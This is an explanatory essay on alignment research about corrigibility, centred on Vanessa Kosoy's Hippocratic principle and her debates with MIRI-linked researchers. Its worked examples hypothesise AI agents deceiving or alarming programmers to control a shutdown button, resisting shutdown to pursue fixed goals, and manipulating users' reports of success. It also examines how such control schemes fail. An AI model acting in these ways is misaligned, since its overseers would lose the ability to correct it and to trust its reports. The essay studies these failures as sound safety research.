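# Vanessa Kosoy's views on corrigibility as an alignment target

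## What is corrigibility, and how does Kosoy approach alignment?

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when its designers correct it, modify it or shut it down. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some alignment researchers want designers to aim mainly for corrigibility, because they doubt that anyone will specify a powerful AI's goals correctly on the first attempt. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, instead looks first for a mathematical statement of what an AI should do, and then for an algorithm that provably does it.

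### The shutdown button

The term "corrigibility" got its technical meaning in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to study whether AI could threaten human survival. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set four requirements for such an AI. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

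Most goals give an AI reasons to resist shutdown and changes to its goal. An agent that maximizes a fixed goal usually achieves more of it by staying on and keeping that goal. This holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now.

Soares and colleagues studied the difficulty in a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. An obvious repair is to reward the agent for shutting down once someone has pressed the button, but the size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from carrying on with its task, and the programmers are as likely to press the button as not. At a cost of one unit of task value, the agent can deceive them, so that they press only one time in ten, or alarm them, so that they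 press nine times in ten. Its expected value then depends on what a shutdown is worth to it:

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Deceive the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing the press when the reward is low and by causing it when the reward is high, perhaps by doing harm on purpose so that the programmers press the button. At a reward of 10, the two outcomes are worth the same and the agent leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that a low enough reward makes it worthwhile to prevent the press, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile to cause it, even if doing so loses the agent some utility.

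That suggests keeping the two outcomes equal at all times, an idea called utility indifference, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong had developed. Write U_N for the agent's normal goal and U_S for the goal of shutting down. After a first action a, the agent receives on top of U_S, if someone presses the button, a correction of

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent now expects the same whether or not anyone presses the button, and it will not pay anything to change the odds. It also stops when told to.

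It has other faults, though. Because the correction cancels whatever the agent would lose in a shutdown, the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

The second fault is that the formula can lead the agent to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values the arm at 10 and the agent builds it.

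Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a solution: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not prevent the press, does not cause it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They knew of no design that met all five. They noticed that the last two conflict, because keeping successors obedient takes time and effort that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its normal goal. They did not know how much time and effort the agent should be willing to give up for this, and said there was "some question about exactly which behaviors should be incentivized".

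### Correctable AI, or AI with the right goals

Alignment researchers have aimed for either an AI that accepts correction or one with goals so good that nobody needs to correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "sovereign" for an extreme version of the second kind, an AI that acts on its own understanding of good values and does not depend on continuing instructions. A sovereign treats a person's command only as information about what that person wants. A corrigible AI, by contrast, submits when people decide to reprogram it, on the assumption that it was probably flawed. Designers may need thousands of attempts to produce an AI they would trust as a sovereign.

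Hardly anyone expects to write good values down by hand, so the usual approach to the second target is value learning, in which the AI infers what people want and acts on it. Kosoy lists value learning as one "alignment strategy" and handing alignment research over to AI as another.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent in a simple game with an off-switch. An AI that always waits for permission does harm if the person in charge approves harmful plans, and an AI that does a great deal of good may do it after disabling the switch. Nayebi could guarantee that his own corrigible design does no harm on average only by adding assumptions, including that the human presses the switch whenever stopping looks better than going on. Corrigibility therefore relies heavily on the person at the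 switch, which is an advantage if the AI's values are the weak point and a drawback if the person is easily fooled.

### Fully updated deference

Value learning can seem to offer both. If an AI is unsure what people want, a person trying to switch it off is evidence that it has made a mistake, which gives the AI its own reason to stop.

Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the AI announces the plan first, and the user knows its value and can veto it, the average rises to 6, so the AI asks. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, builds on this reasoning in what it calls assistance games, where the AI tries to maximize a human's preferences but can only infer them from what the human does.

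Once the AI has studied its user enough to be 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.98 and asking is worth 9.99. If the delay from asking would lose more than 0.01 units of value, the AI acts without asking. It deferred earlier because correction gave it information, and it now has nearly all the information it expects to get. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

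No harm follows if the AI has learned the right thing, but a design error could give it the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in whatever colour humans like best, but does not yet know the colour. Its designers try to shut it down, and point out that it might pick the wrong colour if it carries on. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to consult them, but no reason to let them remove the paperclips from its plans. It does better to resist the shutdown, find out that the answer is red, and proceed. Soares and colleagues had made the same point in 2015 with an AI that is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. That AI would willingly learn the answer but still resist anyone who wanted it to stop drugging people.

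Russell objected that the example assumes the mistake. He argued that an AI would become certain of something so bad only if its designers had initially given the true human preferences a probability of zero. With a more open starting point, it would keep acting cautiously and asking permission. And if its final estimate were off by a tenth of a per cent, people would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would settle far from human values. He added that the AI can stop deferring without reaching certainty, because it stops once it expects no more evidence worth gathering. Since it can foresee this, it has reason to protect itself beforehand.

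The essay attributes the disagreement to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, and the two sides still agree on a good deal. Russell accepts that an AI with a fixed, known goal will not want anyone to switch it off. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce a well-aligned sovereign, but adds that it would still not let people edit the rule. On either view, an AI that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. This matters for Kosoy because one of her proposals, PreDCA, is a form of value learning.

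### How researchers use the term now

More recent definitions keep the core of the 2015 idea but apply it to different things. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to that goal. Formally, a goal is corrigible if, in every situation, the AI's best actions are the same whether a proper signal changes its goal or the goal is sure to survive the signal. An AI that would accept a loss to unplug its off-switch fails this test, because it would have no reason to accept the loss if its goal were safe anyway.

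Hudson gives three reasons a developer might want to change an AI's goal: the developer specified it wrongly, the AI generalized wrongly from its training examples, or the developer's preferences have changed. The third can arise without anyone making a mistake, and even an AI that had learned its user's old preferences perfectly would need to accept the change.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the question further by setting aside honesty and the repair of safety measures. It asks only that an AI shut down on request, and not try to prevent such requests, in circumstances the designer specifies. It also drops the old rule against causing a shutdown, because an AI that sees its own actions leading to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act on their own, defines corrigibility more broadly, as an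 agent's amenability to correction, modification or shutdown by authorized humans. It distinguishes corrigible agents from submissive ones, which follow any instruction, including a malicious one.

Much of the difficulty is in defining the qualifying words. Hudson's definition depends on which updates count as "proper", which he lets designers define as broadly or narrowly as they like. The survey's definition depends on who is authorized. These choices may be easy for a company that runs a chatbot, but they are harder when an AI can influence the people who send the signals, because a correction that the AI has talked someone into may still arrive through the right channel.

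### Requirements first

Kosoy came to these questions from outside academic AI research. She told Petillo in an interview that she earned a degree in mathematics and then worked in software for many years, mostly in computer vision. She became interested through papers by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on mathematical models of general intelligence. She became convinced that the danger was real when she saw that "values" and "agent" could stand for mathematical objects, and that nothing in the mathematics made a capable agent care about people.

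Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, dates from 2018. Its aim is a general mathematical theory of agents, by which she means systems that have goals, learn detailed models of the world and use them to make long-term plans. She begins with a property that a safe and useful AI should have, whereas many alignment researchers begin with a kind of AI that exists or seems likely and ask how to make it safe. She treats any particular algorithm mainly as a way to prove that something can have the desired property.

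The properties Kosoy works with are often regret bounds. Regret is the gap between how well an agent does and how well it would have done had it known from the start what kind of world it was in. A regret bound is a proof that this gap stays small in every world on some list. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her restatement of the programme, shows that such a requirement can be impossible for any algorithm to meet. For example, in one possible world, action A might lead permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, while in another the reverse is true. No agent can guarantee low regret in both, because it can find out which world it is in only by taking a step it cannot undo. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps. The requirement therefore has to change, and one change she has explored is to let the AI hand some decisions to a person who already knows where the traps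 are.

In Kosoy's view, a proof would reduce the question of whether a real AI is safe to whether the mathematical model's assumptions hold in the real system. No one could be certain of the AI's safety from the proof alone. She compares this with computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is their birthday. She thinks experiments do not remove the need for theory, because without a theory it is hard to know whether results will carry over to larger systems or new situations, and the AI she has in mind would face very new situations. She told Petillo that a program that does nothing would be safe but would not solve anything. She wants an AI powerful enough to protect people from other, dangerous AIs.

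Someone who works this way would first ask what a proof of corrigibility would prove. A developer could start sooner by training a model to stop when told and testing whether it does, but this test would miss the fault in the indifferent agent of 2015, which would pass every time and still build machinery that nobody could stop. Its designers found the fault because they could check its formula against written requirements, which included what should happen to successors. A formal definition of corrigibility would also have to specify what counts as manipulation and how much of its other work an AI should give up to remain correctable.

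Kosoy also judges definitions by the theories they support. She starts from plausible assumptions, tries to build a theory on them, and takes it as evidence for the assumptions if the theory turns out to be rich, explanatory and connected to other fields. She does not expect a watertight philosophical argument for any definition. She defends the idea that agents maximize expected utility in this way, citing the control theory, game theory and learning theory built on it. Corrigibility does not yet have a comparable body of theory. Her own closest requirement is the Hippocratic principle, but it has a different subject. Under it, an AI must not leave its user worse off, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had acted alone.

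## Does Kosoy think corrigibility is well defined, necessary or sufficient?

Kosoy does not think corrigibility is well defined by itself. On 30 November 2021, she argued on the forum LessWrong that the term has a definite meaning only once people specify which parts of an AI's design they assume to be free of flaws. In the discussion that followed in December, she added that corrigibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

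### The argument of November 2021

Kosoy began with the usual definition of corrigibility and asked why designers would want to modify their AI at all. She answered that they probably made mistakes in the first version, and in particular failed to align it. But they have to build corrigibility into that first version too. If they expect to have made a mistake bad enough to destroy alignment, she asked, why would they not also have made one that destroys corrigibility?

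Designers could add a mechanism that restores the AI's willingness to accept correction, but that mechanism would be part of the same first version and could also have flaws. Kosoy wrote that to avoid needing an endless series of safeguards, designers must assume that the first version is free of certain kinds of flaw. Corrigibility is then well posed relative to that assumption. She chooses the Hippocratic principle, which assumes that the AI has some reliable, though perhaps incomplete, information about its user's policy and preferences.

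This argument does not prove that corrigibility is impossible, or even that it is as hard to achieve as alignment. Designers often have good reason to trust one part of a system more than another. But if Kosoy's argument is right, they must say which part they trust, and critics can then ask whether that trust is justified.

### The exchange with Charlie Steiner

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, replied that people may understand corrigibility before they understand alignment. He thought that the people most interested in corrigibility imagine a situation where they can list simple properties they want from a corrigible AI but don't clearly know what they want from an aligned one. They would build an unaligned AI slightly below human level and experiment on it while they worked out alignment. Steiner acknowledged that this description might be a straw man, because the plan made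 little strategic sense to him.

Steiner's suggestion offers an answer to Kosoy's question, which is that designers can trust the corrigible part because it is the part they understand. Her reply was mainly about motives. She doubted that MIRI had introduced corrigibility for this reason. As she understood MIRI's view, nobody would have time to experiment on a slightly subhuman AI, so designers would need a fairly good idea from the start of what to do with a superhuman one. She suggested that Steiner might have meant that people who could not yet build an AI to create a perfect world would first build one that only stops unaligned AIs, then take their time working out the rest. She accepted that plan but did not see what it had to do with corrigibility.

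MIRI funded Kosoy's work as a research associate, but she has described herself as "not privy to its internal operation", so her reading of MIRI was an informed outsider's. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later post on why MIRI expects alignment to be difficult, partly supports both Kosoy and Steiner. It describes corrigibility as a safety net that lets developers test and improve AIs that are not yet perfectly aligned, which is close to Steiner's picture. But it also says the whole point is for corrigibility to hold in new situations and at new levels of capability, which fits Kosoy's view that MIRI was not planning only for weak AI.

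In the same reply, Kosoy wrote that corrigibility is not strictly necessary for safety, because in theory an AI could resist modification in some situations and still always do the right thing. But she added that in practice resistance is "an enormous red flag". Developers cannot directly see whether an AI's goals are good, so they should treat resistance as a sign that something has gone wrong.

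Kosoy also wrote that corrigibility isn't sufficient, because a corrigible AI could cause catastrophic harm before anyone noticed the problem and fixed it. How much this matters depends on how fast the AI acts and whether people can undo what it does. Nayebi's later proof that corrigibility and benefit are independent relied on a person who approves harmful plans, whereas in Kosoy's case the person may have excellent judgement and still be too late to prevent the harm.

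### How large is the margin of error?

Designers hope that corrigibility will give them some margin of error. They could build an AI that is corrigible but only approximately aligned, and fix the remaining mistakes later. Kosoy accepted this way of dividing the problem, but called it underspecified until someone says how big the margin is and along which dimensions.

If the margin were unlimited along every dimension, any corrigible AI would end up aligned, however bad its initial flaws, and requiring approximate alignment would exclude nothing. Achieving corrigibility would then amount to achieving alignment, and Kosoy saw no reason in that case to talk about corrigibility separately. If there were no margin, the AI would have to be aligned from the start, leaving nothing to correct. Corrigibility is a useful separate target only between these extremes, where it can correct only some errors.

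Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply. Its designers told it to keep the pressure up but forgot to mention purity. They also built a separate mechanism that recognizes the operators' stop command and halts the AI, and they gave the AI no reason to interfere with it. When the operators notice that the water is foul, they stop the AI and correct its goal. This design tolerates any error in the goal, as long as the stop mechanism works and the AI leaves it alone.

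Suppose a single learned model both infers what the operators want and determines whether a command really comes from them. If the model misclassifies anyone who worries about purity as a saboteur, the AI will neglect purity and also ignore the command to stop.

The difference can be large even if each part is as reliable as before. Suppose the goal is wrong in 20 per cent of such designs and the stop mechanism fails in 10 per cent. The two failures occur together in 2 per cent of designs if they are independent, but in 10 per cent if they share a cause and the stop mechanism fails only where the goal is also wrong. Even a perfect stop mechanism would not protect residents who drank the water before the operators noticed.

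Some formal proposals do specify how much error they tolerate. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman (2019) described a safety layer for agents that maximize a goal, even a complex and opaque one. The layer uses a correction like the one in utility indifference and also gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer. Holtman proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, roughly those without forces strong enough to break the safety features. His design therefore tolerates almost any error in the goal but relies on the layer being intact.

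*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes how trained systems can acquire goals of their own. In the discussion of Holtman's work, one of its co-authors objected that the hardest part would be getting a trained AI to learn the correction at all. Holtman agreed that training might not reproduce the correction faithfully and said he would rather add it as a layer to the finished AI, though he did not know whether anyone could do that with a neural network. This is a practical form of Kosoy's worry, because if one training process produces both the goal and the willingness to accept correction, a fault in that process can spoil both.

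Hudson's more recent construction likewise makes an AI with nearly any goal accept updates, but only those that people request through designated channels. It depends on those channels and on the AI's predictions of the reward it would receive if it could prevent an update without giving anything up.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) gave a possible answer to Kosoy's question in his essay *Corrigibility*, four years before she asked it. He used the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in effective control. Corrigibility in this sense covers some of the gap Kosoy pointed out between being correctable and being safe, since an AI that avoids unpleasant surprises gives people more time to step in.

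Christiano's AI acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. It switches off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to. Its understanding of the overseer's preferences may be somewhat wrong, but it can still tell that the overseer would like that understanding to improve, so it helps the overseer improve it and builds successors that share the overseer's preferences more closely. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction" because many imperfect starting points would lead to an acceptable result.

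Christiano thought the AI's willingness to improve could survive its initial flaws because some preferences are much easier to predict than others. An AI does not need an accurate model of human values to know that people dislike being lied to, or that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button. He also thought it was easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a clever deception. He was less hopeful about an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer. With such an AI, a slight difference in values could turn the two into adversaries, much as a single fault disabled both safeguards in the water example.

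Christiano's margin allows the AI to be wrong about people's long-term values or their philosophical views, but it must be right about their simple wishes concerning honesty and control. Its predictions must also stay reliable in situations unlike its training, a problem he mostly set aside. He conceded that corrigibility learned in training "is not itself an adequate protection" against failures of that kind. He also accepted that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin, and wanted designers to make such changes unlikely. He did not say how close is close enough, and he gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and that would matter for analysing AI systems.

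Holtman also worried that an AI of Christiano's kind might find human preferences much easier to model once it had made everyone addicted to an extreme drug. Its model would then be accurate, but people's approval would mean very little. Christiano expected the AI to foresee that the overseer would object to any plan to manipulate people. That seems plausible for a drug, but less so for slow forms of influence that the overseer might not recognize as manipulation.

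### Harms's case for corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms went further in *0. CAST* (2024), proposing that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He works at MIRI but developed the proposal independently. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), a later version, describes the goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI. Harms was not replying to Kosoy, who does not appear on his long corrigibility reading list, but his proposal bears directly on her challenge.

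Harms argued that corrigibility is nearly the only useful goal that gives an AI no reason to protect the goal from change, so an almost-corrigible AI should help its developers make it more corrigible. Any other goals they added could give it reasons to resist. An AI with only this goal would not need good values of its own, so the proposal leaves a lot of room for mistakes about human values. However, it requires an AI that starts close to corrigible and developers who understand corrigibility well enough to refine it slowly. It also requires wise people in charge, because Harms considered such an AI extremely vulnerable to misuse. He warned from the beginning that an almost-corrigible AI might instead become less corrigible over time, and he did not know which tendency would be stronger.

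Part of Harms's case is that corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values. In 2022, Kosoy had disputed a related argument by Yudkowsky, that human values are too complex to teach an AI on the first attempt. She replied that a big part of the task, finding another agent and working out its values, is not complicated, because "agents" and "values" are natural concepts. In her view, the particular things people want are an accident of evolution, but the AI's designers would not have to write them down. If she is right, corrigibility's advantage in simplicity is smaller than Harms supposed.

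In November 2025 Harms added warnings to his own work. One concerned a formula he had proposed as a measure of how much power a person has, which the AI was supposed to maximize. In simplified form it reads

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random, and v(…) is how good an outcome is according to v. The outcome f depends on the person's real values, written first, and the values their action expresses, written second. The formula compares what happens when the action expresses v with what happens when it expresses v′. Harms had expected this to reward an AI for doing what people ask of it through their actions.

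A made-up example shows how the formula fails. Suppose a person is equally likely to want apples or pears. The fruit they want is worth 10 to them, the other fruit 0, and a ruined world −100. An obedient AI delivers whichever fruit the person's action indicates. It scores 0 when v and v′ are the same and 10 when they differ, for an average of 5. A second AI ruins the world when the action fits the person's real values and obeys when it doesn't. It scores 0 when v and v′ are the same and 110 when they differ, for an average of 55. The formula therefore ranks the second AI higher, even though that AI would ruin the world, since people's actions usually fit their values.

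Harms kept the formula only as a cautionary tale. As far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had seriously checked it. The error was in the definition of corrigibility itself, which makes it a good example of what Kosoy had asked about in 2021. A wide margin for mistakes about human values would not have helped, and an AI with no other goal would have had nothing to restrain it. But the broader proposal does not depend on this formula, and Harms still thought corrigibility was the best target for anyone who insists on building such an AI.

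His second warning was that an AI may behave almost corrigibly and yet have a design very far from that of a fully corrigible one. Harms gave the example of neural networks that could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Developers would then have to switch to a new kind of system, and such a large change could easily take them out of the basin of attraction.

He also came to expect that developers without a better theory would run out of visible faults to correct long before the AI was reliably corrigible. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay written after its author discussed the problem with Harms, compares the task to building a cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find there, but they need a theory of waves and wear to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm in ten years. An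 AI might face its equivalent of the storm after it has helped run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training the AI on each observed fault may remove the cause, or it may only teach the AI to pass the test.

The essay distinguishes this from MIRI's original idea, in which designers must ensure in advance that the AI continues to understand, as it learns, that it may be flawed. They could then correct everything else by trial and error. That is the kind of assumption Kosoy asked for, but the essay regards it as very hard to meet in a realistic AI. The essay accepts that each corrected fault helps a little, but considers trying to reach corrigibility itself by trial and error almost certain to fail. The author bases this on working through imagined designs and looking for faults that tests would miss, and admits that this method can exaggerate the risk.

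Kosoy had described the missing theory more specifically in her 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. She wrote that nobody knows which assumptions about the world would explain how well deep learning generalizes from its training data, and that knowing them would let researchers predict some of a trained system's inner properties. She regarded this as a gap in present mathematical knowledge, which leaves open the possibility that researchers will one day show that a trained AI's corrigibility is sound.

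## How does the Hippocratic principle make an AI defer to its user?

An AI can always satisfy the Hippocratic principle by letting the user do everything, since the user then ends up no worse off than without the AI. Kosoy wanted to know when an AI could safely do more. She built on her earlier work on delegation, in which the AI can let the user choose the next action.

### Learning without fatal mistakes

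A learning agent usually finds out what its actions do by trying them, which can be disastrous if one leads into a trap. To avoid this, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that knows neither its environment nor its goal, but can at any point let an advisor who knows both choose the action. Her first proof required an advisor whose most likely choice was always the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes this requirement for agents that can observe their own reward. The advisor then only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one.

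In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for agents of this kind. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the result. In the earlier example, action A is safe and B is a trap in one possible world, and the reverse is true in the other. If the advisor never steps into a trap, the agent can learn which world it is in from a single delegation, because whichever action the advisor takes must be safe.

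In larger problems, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. From time to time it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

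The agent needs less help as it learns. If it plans 16 times as far ahead, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations only doubles. Her bound on total regret grows eightfold, so her bound on average regret per round halves. Delegating every time could give worse results, because the proof allows for an advisor who chooses well only occasionally.

Kosoy's proof covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) later proved that in their own setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help also achieves low regret. This holds for every Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, including those with irreversible losses. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues,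 2026), the agent also applies what it learns in one state to similar states.

Delegation gives the user less control than a shutdown button would, because the agent decides when to hand over control and the user cannot take it back. Kosoy kept this arrangement for the Hippocratic principle, where the user and the AI share one channel, such as a keyboard, and the AI controls who is using it.

Kosoy dropped the assumption that the user never steps into a trap, an assumption few people working on a dangerous problem could meet. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who wrote a long commentary on her approach, gave the example of a user who plays Russian roulette once and survives. A delegating AI might conclude that the game is safe and sign the user up for many more rounds. An AI with a fallible user needs a different standard, and Kosoy used the user's own chances as that standard.

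### The principle as a formula

Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle on LessWrong on 17 March 2021. With slightly simplified notation, it requires that for every T,

E_w∼ζ [ ( E[V_w(T) | π_w, μ_w] − E[V_w(T) | π_AI, μ_w] )₊ ] ≤ ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | A possible universe, including a particular kind of user |
| ζ | The AI's prior, meaning the probability it gives each universe at the start |
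| μ_w | The environment in universe w |
| π_w | The user's policy in w, meaning what the user would do in each situation |
| π_AI | The AI's policy, including its choices to delegate |
| T | The event that marks when to measure the outcome, which is certain to happen under any policy |
| V_w(T) | The value of the situation after T, from the user's point of view in w |
| (x)₊ | x if x is positive, and otherwise 0 |
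| E | Expected value |
| ε | A small allowance for harm |

For each universe, the formula calculates how much better the user would have done without the AI, or uses zero if the AI did better. The average of these losses over all universes must not exceed ε.

The AI is cautious because the Hippocratic principle counts improvements as zero. The earlier plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, depending on what the user wants. If the user alone would achieve 0, acting is worth 2 on average, but the principle counts only the losses, which average 4. If ε is 0.1, the AI is not allowed to act, even if success would be worth a million.

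Once the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is good, the average loss is only 0.01, so it may go ahead without asking. A Hippocratic AI can therefore stop deferring as it learns, like the AI in MIRI's problem of fully updated deference. But the Hippocratic AI must be confident that acting does no harm, while the AI in MIRI's problem needs only to expect that asking is not worth the delay.

Kosoy wants the principle because it bears on whether a person should switch such an AI on or keep looking for a better design. Continuing to look is one of the things the user might do alone, and the principle guarantees that the AI will do at least as well as that, apart from the small allowance. So by the user's own beliefs, running the AI is at least as good as waiting.

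### Small steps towards success

To show that an AI could satisfy the principle and still be useful, Kosoy described Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, or HTDL. The user has a task that will either succeed or fail, such as building a defence against hostile AI. The AI first learns what the user tends to do, largely by delegating and watching. It then works in a cycle:

1. The user reports a timeline, which gives the chances of success and failure over different periods if the user carries on alone.
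2. The AI considers the courses of action the user might take over the next short period. It rates each by the chance of eventual success that it expects the user to report at the end.
3. The AI chooses at random from the best-rated fraction of these courses, weighted by how likely the user was to take them, and carries out its choice.
4. The user reports a new timeline. If failure still looks unlikely in the near future, the AI can plan another manoeuvre.

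Choosing from the best-rated fraction of courses of action is called quantilization. Taking the one with the highest rating would be dangerous, because the AI might find a way to make the user report success without achieving it. Byrnes gave the example of a user who eats a cannabis brownie, becomes very optimistic and is then less likely to finish the task. Kosoy calls this kind of false report corruption, which covers both manipulating the user and hacking the channel that carries the reports.

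HTDL counts corruption as failing the task. A user who sees little chance of failing in the next hour must therefore also see little chance of being corrupted in that hour. If the chance of corruption under the user's own policy is ε (a different quantity from the allowance above) and the AI chooses from the best-rated fraction φ, then

chance of corruption under the AI ≤ ε/φ.

Suppose the user has a 0.1 per cent chance of corruption in the next hour, and the AI chooses from the best-rated 10 per cent of outcomes. In the worst case, every corrupted outcome falls within that 10 per cent, so the chance of corruption rises tenfold to 1 per cent.

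The AI can compare this risk with what it expects to gain. Suppose the user now reports a 40 per cent chance of eventual success, and the best-rated tenth would lead to reports averaging 45 per cent. Even if 1 per cent of cases end in corruption and certain failure, the true average is at least 44 per cent, provided the other reports are accurate, so the manoeuvre is worth making. A smaller φ might produce better reports but would also allow more corruption. If no choice of φ guarantees an improvement, the AI can delegate.

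The same calculation fails for the whole task. This user has a 60 per cent chance of eventual failure, and dividing that by 10 per cent gives 600 per cent, which rules nothing out because it is above 100 per cent. Kosoy pointed out that people mostly want AI for tasks that are hard for them, so they often expect to fail eventually but seldom soon. The calculation is therefore more useful for short manoeuvres.

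The guarantee relies on the user's estimate of near-term failure. If the real chance of corruption in the next hour were 2 per cent, the AI could raise it to 20 per cent and cancel the gain. Users may well underestimate this risk, particularly if they have never met that kind of manipulation. Ten manoeuvres with a 1 per cent chance of corruption each could also add up to a total chance of nearly 10 per cent, so the gain from each has to exceed its risk.

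### Would the AI resist an upgrade?

In her comment of 30 November 2021, Kosoy argued that corrigibility needs a stated assumption and called the Hippocratic principle "a particular crystallization of corrigibility". The principle assumes reliable information about the user, which can come from timelines, the user's choices or another source. Because that information may be incomplete, people may have a reason to improve the AI later.

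Kosoy argued that the AI would not resist such an improvement. It could resist only if it was highly confident that resisting was harmless, not merely harmless on average. If the improvement is beneficial and the AI's information is reliable, it cannot be that confident.

Kosoy's example is an HTDL agent whose user wants to upgrade it to "Hippocratic CIRL". CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal version of an assistance game. The upgraded AI would have a more sophisticated model of how behaviour relates to preferences. To stop the upgrade, the HTDL agent would need a strategy that stays close to what the user might do and ends with a favourable report from the user. A user who wants the upgrade is unlikely to sabotage it, and would probably report worse prospects after finding that the AI had sabotaged it. Kosoy thought it "quite unlikely" that a strategy meeting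 both conditions exists.

The upgraded agent would still have to satisfy the Hippocratic constraint, which matters because CIRL alone does not guarantee obedience. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that a CIRL agent may ignore a person's instructions if the person acts less than rationally or if the agent starts with inaccurate beliefs about what people want.

Kosoy's argument is persuasive when the user wants a good upgrade and the AI understands the user well. The principle gives less protection if the AI has misread the user, because the AI could then be wrongly confident that resistance is harmless. It also protects the user's wishes, whereas the usual definition of corrigibility concerns the designers. If a company wants to change an AI and the user objects, the principle gives the AI no reason to side with the company.

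Byrnes was suspicious of indirect arguments of this type, in which someone defines what the AI should do, proves that it will do nearly that, and concludes that it will not seize its off-switch because doing so would score badly. He could not point to a specific flaw, but felt that corrigibility had been "magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy replied that in cryptography, a proof can rule out every possible attack without listing any, as long as its mathematical assumptions hold. Such proofs take a lot of hard work and still rest on assumptions that nobody knows how to prove, though she said there is high confidence in them.

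Byrnes worried more specifically that a capable learning system might develop its own aims while learning to predict the user. He expected that nobody could prove a regret bound for such a system without first tackling that problem directly. Kosoy answered that her framework includes this problem as the possibility of malign hypotheses in the AI's prior. If so, the problem moves into ζ, and someone still has to solve it before the AI's information about the user counts as reliable.

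The principle also does not cover what an AI does outside its intended output channel, for example by exploiting a fault in the computer's operating system. Kosoy treats this as a separate problem. One solution she has suggested is to run the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but is extremely slow.

### The cost of staying close to the user

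About six months after Kosoy's proposal, Charlie Steiner objected that the proposal seemed to let an AI reach good outcomes only through situations that people recognize as good. Chess programs beat people partly with moves that look bad to human players. He admitted that a program might beat every human player using only moves that people approve of. But he thought people would often approve for the wrong reasons, and he did not want an AI that regularly relied on such mistakes.

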